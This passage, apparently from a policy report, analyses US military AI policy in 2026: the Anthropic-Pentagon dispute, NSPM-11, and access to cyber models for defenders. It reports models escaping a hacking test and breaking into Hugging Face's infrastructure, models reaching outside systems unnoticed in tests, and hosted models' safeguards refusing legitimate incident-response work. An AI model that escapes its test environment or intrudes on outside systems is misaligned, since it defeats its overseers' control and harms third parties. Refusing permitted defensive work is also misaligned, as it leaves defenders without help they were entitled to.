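"Model objectivity" was to be another main criterion. Hegseth barred models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers, and gave the chief digital and AI officer 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks. *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) records that he called for "objectively truthful" AI in a speech that month. Accuracy matters to commanders because, as research from the Institute for National Strategic Studies points out, AI on military networks affects which data count and which options they see. A benchmark can check whether a model gives the correct range of a missile, but it is much harder to score answers to disputed political questions, where whoever writes the answer key decides what counts as objective.

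Plummer had expected political appointees and lawyers to define trust by explainability and human control, and to slow adoption. But Hegseth, a political appointee, put speed and objectivity first.

He also directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Vendors could then no longer prohibit lawful uses.

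### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By February 2026 its model, Claude, was the only frontier model on classified military networks, Fattahi wrote. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

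Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, told Pirate Wires (2026) that Biden's officials had not been paying attention when they signed the first contracts. That cannot explain the July 2025 contract, because Trump had been in office for six months by then. According to Rosen, the administration had accepted Anthropic's limits at the time.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

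The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth issued his own order a couple of hours later, according to Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). OpenAI soon announced a deal with the Pentagon. Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations reported that OpenAI claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted, and more. If so, either the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, or OpenAI's terms did little more than restate the law.

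Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September). Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Quartz (2026).

The war with Iran began within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry wrote in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that Central Command had used Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military was relying on Claude in combat while its civilian leaders were arranging to remove it, so the dependence Plummer had warned of already existed.

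### The case for each side

*Anthropic and the DoW* quotes the best short statement of the government's position, from Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state. "No private company can dictate normative terms of use" for the most sensitive military systems, he wrote, because elected leaders must control them and a company might switch its system off. Plummer's worry about suppliers with different incentives supports this position. A model is also harder to inspect than a missile. Its maker can change how it behaves from one version to the next, and the buyer may not notice the change until the model refuses an order.

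This problem exists whenever a company trains and updates its own model, as OpenAI does. A clause allowing any lawful use gives the Pentagon a legal right, but the Pentagon has to test the model to find out what the training has done to it. Kane and Chaudhry questioned whether the Pentagon could evaluate what it was deploying.

The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* attacked Amodei more personally. It said that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25 percent and builds the technology anyway, and argued that he therefore has no moral high ground. Even if that is true, it does not show that his two limits are wrong.

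In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for defense and listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's military uses. He objected that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. A standard of "any lawful use" would permit this. As far as Anthropic knew, its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance had not held up the military's adoption of Claude.

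The weak point in Amodei's position is who would interpret the limits. Somebody has to decide when a weapon counts as fully autonomous, and a company answers to its owners. Congress could settle both matters by statute, and would have a better claim to do so than Hegseth or Amodei.

The government's case for ending the contract was therefore respectable, but designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk is harder to defend. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied to Lewin that the Pentagon could simply not renew the contract. Wildeford noted in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that officials normally kept the label for Chinese equipment such as Huawei's and had not applied it even to DeepSeek. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Plummer's employer, also objected in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) that the move could stifle American innovators. The Pentagon did have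 one reason to go further than cancellation, because its contractors can build Claude into systems they supply, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not have affected those systems.

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, a military procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in a different court under each. A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction in late March, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation under the procurement statute was unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on the use of AI.

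The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on the 2018 act, ruling 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were wise.

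### More suppliers

By then the Pentagon had found replacements. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), it presented the number of vendors as a way to avoid depending on any one of them. One company's refusal would now do less damage, though the choice of models is narrower than the list suggests because several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

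The military still depends on the industry as a whole. In *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Cogs of War, 2026), Elbaum argued that distillation of public models also threatens the Pentagon systems built on them. Adding vendors does not help with that and may give adversaries more models to copy. A Fox News opinion piece called for the government to own its core defense algorithms, but Plummer's objection about talent and money applies to that too. Smaller firms offer a partial alternative. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes veteran-run or veteran-financed companies whose models are meant to keep working when an enemy cuts the connection, which was Plummer's first test for operators.

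Of Plummer's four questions, these events came closest to answering the one about power. The Pentagon can shut out a supplier that insists on limits, and it has chosen to rely on many companies instead of building its own models. Hegseth set the criteria for trust himself, which settles for now who defines it, but Plummer's question of how much say operators should have is still open. The use of AI outside war is also unsettled. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, and Plummer's would also have covered foreign civilians outside conflict zones, but the dispute produced no rule for either group. In Iran, the military used AI to speed up target selection, a job its staffs already did, though "AI-first" implies remaking the armed services.

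## The June 2026 memorandum and how to carry it out

NSM-25 was still in force during the dispute over Claude, but it had no rule on how far a vendor could limit the military's use of a model. Trump issued one in the first week of June 2026. On 2 June he signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government early access to their most capable models, and on 5 June he signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25.

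War on the Rocks discussed both documents on 9 June in the Warcast, its podcast for members. According to the public notes to Ryan Fedasiuk and Grace Parcover's episode *Trump's New AI Policies* (2026), the administration signed them after resisting federal oversight of AI for months. Companies can decline the oversight in the order, so the change was smaller than the notes suggest.

### The order of 2 June

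Trump had planned to sign the order at a ceremony on 21 May. The White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking and other cyber abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Biden's 2023 order counted computing operations, which a company could check for itself. Under Trump's order, a company may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. But because the new threshold depends on what a model can do, it can include a small model that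 is good at hacking and exclude a huge one that isn't.

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a few large banks on 1 October. Over the summer, it can ask whether the model is likely to qualify. If the NSA director decides that the model does qualify, the company can give government testers access from 1 September, under agreed protections for its secrets, and work out with officials which banks or utilities should have the model first. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these "trusted partners", so the public release may come later. If the testers find something alarming on 20 September, they can warn the company, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. It also expressly rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement.

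The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form." It also described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, but the Commerce Department's CAISI had already announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI then took the notice down. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, connected the removal with a dispute between Commerce and national security officials over who should do the testing. Commerce largely lost that dispute, as the order gives it only a consulting role, through NIST.

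The order is also narrower than NSM-25, covering only cyber abilities. NSM-25 also had government testers check whether models could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither June document openly assigns that work to anyone, though CAISI can continue its unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks under Lutnick's 2025 instructions.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to a news report quoted by the blog Techdirt. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Keeping the tests secret is reasonable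 because developers could train their models to pass published tests. Secrecy about the participants is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme covers every leading laboratory or only a couple.

### NSPM-11 compared with NSM-25

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. This description is right about the emphasis but a little unfair to NSM-25, which also pressed agencies to adopt AI faster. The table compares NSM-25 and its companion framework with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

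| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | A working group had 210 days to recommend new purchasing rules | Agencies had 120 days to revise their own procedures and bring in models from several vendors |
| Testing | AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department tested for dangerous abilities | The NSA and ODNI write standard methods for testing national security AI |
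| Theft and copying | Intelligence review, supply-chain study, screening of foreign investment | Partnerships with willing companies, including against distillation |
| Vendors' control | No rule | No vendor may be able to disable a system the military depends on |
| Accountability | Prohibited uses, and precautions for high-impact ones | General legal duties, with a governance policy to follow in 90 days |
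| Commerce Department | Industry's main contact for testing | Not mentioned |

Trump wants the newest models available "without delay", but NSPM-11 sets no target like Hegseth's in January, which was 30 days after public release. Its 120-day deadline, 3 October, was for revising procedures. By the same date, agencies had to develop an AI curriculum for their staff, begin setting up a reserve of outside experts, and start exchanges for sharing data and models. Much of this continues NSM-25, which also told agencies to hire technical staff and share AI systems. Both memoranda depend on Congress for money.

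NSPM-11 provides for common methods of judging whether a model suits national security work, which AISI's tests did not cover. These methods should let one agency rely on another's trials, which could speed up adoption more than AISI's tests would have. But NSPM-11 drops the order for the Energy Department to check new models for nuclear risks. A classified annex may restore some of this work.

NSPM-11's new provision on copying AI models appeared on the same day as Elbaum's article on distillation. The memorandum directs agencies to share intelligence with AI companies, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff and improve the security of data centers. Arnold had wanted to impose several of these measures on the riskiest laboratories, whereas Trump offers them to companies that want them. The intelligence is probably the most useful measure against distillation, because a company needs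 to know which of its paying customers are copying its model, and vetting its own staff won't reveal that.

### What vendors may no longer control

The rule on vendors is the largest addition. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

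A company that is forbidden by contract from switching off a model would still be able to do so. If the word "capability" is taken literally, agencies would have to run important models on computers that the vendor cannot reach. Refusals are harder to classify, because a model trained to decline certain requests may prevent a use even though nobody at the company has touched it since delivery. The approval rule could also slow the adoption Trump wants if officials have to study each significant update before they accept it.

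Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This requirement covers subcontracts, and the dispute with Anthropic made its meaning clear to vendors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Exceptions under NSPM-11 let agencies keep a supplier that the policy would exclude, whereas the one-year waivers in Biden's framework let them skip safety practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected agencies to turn the memorandum's broad principles into more exact contract requirements for vendors.

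NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which most naturally includes the framework and its list of prohibited uses. Losing the ban on taking people out of nuclear decisions matters less than losing the rules on immigration decisions, because the nuclear ban restated existing policy. In place of the list, Trump prohibited using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and made commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. The privacy group EPIC objected, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that the memorandum offers only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The complaint is fair on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law and does not affect the purchase of Americans' location records, which was Amodei's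 main worry.

Some of the lost precautions may return. The governance policy, due on 3 September, was to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules still require extra care with high-impact AI. The Pentagon was to revise its directive on autonomous weapons by the same date.

### Ondrejka's case for defenders

Two months after Trump signed NSPM-11, War on the Rocks published *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). Cory Ondrejka, a former Navy officer and former vice president at Google and Meta, supported the policy but thought it had not yet reached the people who needed it. He praised its promise to provide the best models without delay and connected that promise with "decision dominance", which means seeing, deciding and acting faster than an adversary can respond.

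His main example was a breach at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability run with reduced safety limits. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. In two of them, the affected organizations had not noticed.

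Hugging Face's responders had to analyze a record of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety controls blocked the requests because the material included real attack commands and the controls could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

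Ondrejka concluded that restrictions on the best tools mostly constrain people who follow the rules, because attackers can use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software while American defenders have to go through authorization, procurement, compliance and audit. He proposed verified access to full-strength cyber models for qualified defenders at federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and cleared contractors. The system would log what they did and admit new users quickly in a major emergency. He also wanted the government to fund American open models, since classified networks cannot call a commercial service over the internet.

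He conceded the main objection, that he was treating a real danger as a mere obstacle. "The skeptic is right", he wrote. The skills used to reconstruct an attack can also be used to build one, an intruder could steal a defender's credentials, and a dishonest employee would want the unrestricted model he was recommending. He still thought logged access was better than the present situation, in which attackers use similar capabilities with no oversight.

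### Would verified access have helped Hugging Face?

Trusted access might have helped Hugging Face if the company had arranged it in advance. OpenAI has a trusted access program for security teams and added Hugging Face to it after the breach, but it is unclear whether membership would have let these particular requests through. Ondrejka's list might not have covered Hugging Face either, because the company is not a federal agency and does not obviously count as critical infrastructure or a cleared contractor. In that case, it would have had to rely on his emergency admissions.

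Even with full access to a commercial model, the responders would have had to send the attack records, and the credentials in them, to an outside company. Hugging Face said one benefit of GLM-5.2 was that none of this data left its systems. Keeping the data in-house looks wiser in hindsight, since the intruder turned out to belong to one of the leading sellers of commercial models. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run on their own machines before an incident happens. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

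The case therefore supports Ondrejka's proposal for American open models better than his proposal for verified access. But attackers can download an open model too, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. If it is much better at this work than the Chinese models already available, it helps both attackers and defenders. Arnold would have made the most dangerous models state secrets, so the two War on the Rocks contributors want opposite policies for those models.

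Ondrejka also feared that lessons from American incidents would "migrate onto somebody else's technology". That did not happen directly here, because a Chinese developer learns nothing when an American company runs downloaded weights privately. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treated the episode as a sign that the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. For a defender, the practical dangers are that the supply of good Chinese models might stop, or that someone might have tampered with one.

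The breach also illustrates the risk of verified access. The intruder obtained several of Hugging Face's credentials. If the company had held a key to an unrestricted commercial model, that key would have been worth stealing too. Logs would help investigators trace its use later, but stopping a thief would take live monitoring and keys that expire quickly. OpenAI's models also did the damage while running with reduced limits, which is roughly how defenders want to use them. Ondrejka did not settle how much freedom to allow. He asked for "unfettered use" under a company's own security norms, then in the next paragraph defended a "logged, scoped system", which requires someone to set the scope.

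His most practical idea was to measure how long an authorized defender waits for the best available tool. He also suggested reporting how often models refuse approved defensive work and how often defenders fall back on foreign models. The government could start collecting these figures without settling the larger argument. It would also need to count misuse, since officials can cut waiting times and refusals by approving everyone.

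The voluntary scheme in the June order would have done little to prevent the breach, even if it had been ready in time. It concerns models on their way to release, and OpenAI said one of the models involved was a research prototype it never intended to release. Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in a Fortune article that oversight has to reach advanced systems that companies use internally (summarized in CSET's *Helen Toner*, 2026).

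### Planning software and the test range

Ondrejka extended his argument from hacking to the software that helps commanders plan, though he admitted that the breach by itself proved nothing about that software. He thought both cases involved untested AI entering serious use. A hacked server usually leaves signs that something is wrong, but a planning model that misjudges an enemy's options may look convincing until the military needs it in a crisis, which is what it was bought for.

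He wanted tests with hostile scenarios, poor communications, incomplete intelligence and realistic physics. Success would mean that trusted American operators made better decisions, faster, with the software. For example, two staffs at a range could plan the resupply of the same island, one with the software and one without, while the organizers cut radio links and plant a false report. This is close to Plummer's test for operators, but it usefully adds a comparison group. Judging which plan was better would still be hard, because no exercise can show what a real enemy would have done.

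Ondrejka disclosed that he is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands and has a commercial interest in both the access rules and the test ranges he proposed. He replied that a rigorous range would find faults in Onebrief's products as readily as in a competitor's. That is reasonable, but he also wanted the range to have "real procurement authority", so passing its tests could become a way to win contracts. His commercial interest is strongest in this part of his argument, which also has the least evidence because he gave no example of planning software failing.

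Better evidence came later. A week after his article, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the war with Iran had shown that AI was now central to American warfighting. On 18 September, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led to American military action against a Chinese ship. According to CNN's story, as quoted in Shostack's *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (2026), an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo. Aircraft were already in the air, and officials looked closely at the report only just before the planned operation. One of CNN's unnamed sources said it "almost started a war".

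The episode fits Ondrejka's description of a quiet failure, though the tool was a chatbot and not planning software. A test range might have shown how often such a chatbot makes this kind of mistake, but it would not have made anyone check the report earlier. Earlier checking depends on training and on whether analysts have to disclose their use of AI.

The government's commitment to a range is weaker than Ondrejka implied. NSPM-11 ordered a roadmap for advanced computing by 3 September that "should include" a test range, if Congress provides the money. The AI Action Plan had recommended a virtual proving ground at the Pentagon a year earlier. Ondrejka rightly wanted named owners and firm deadlines, so that the range would not become "another study".

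### Progress by the end of 2026

The most visible result of the June order is the Gold Eagle Initiative, a clearinghouse for software flaws run by government and industry. The order gave the Treasury, working with other agencies, 30 days to set it up, and the White House (2026) announced it in mid-July. Participants report flaws, officials check and rank them, and the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. At the launch, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Brookings had raised a similar worry about the reports that Biden's order required, and a collection of unrepaired flaws would be even more useful to a foreign spy than those reports.

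In August the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury added a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to repair first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Ondrejka had approved of Gold Eagle but correctly complained that it did not fix access, since a list of urgent flaws does not stop a model from refusing a defender's requests.

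Another part of the June order gave the cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue guidance to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, so Trump had already named many of the defenders Ondrejka had in mind. The government does not appear to have published how many of them have received such a model, or how long they waited.

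The White House also does not appear to have published the September roadmap or announced a site or budget for the test range. Ondrejka expected the annual defense bill to decide the range's future. The bill can create the program and assign responsibility for it, but the money normally comes from a separate appropriations act. Others want the bill to limit military AI as well as support it. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to write protections for safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations into the fiscal year 2027 bill. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing in early December whether to add stricter chip export controls.
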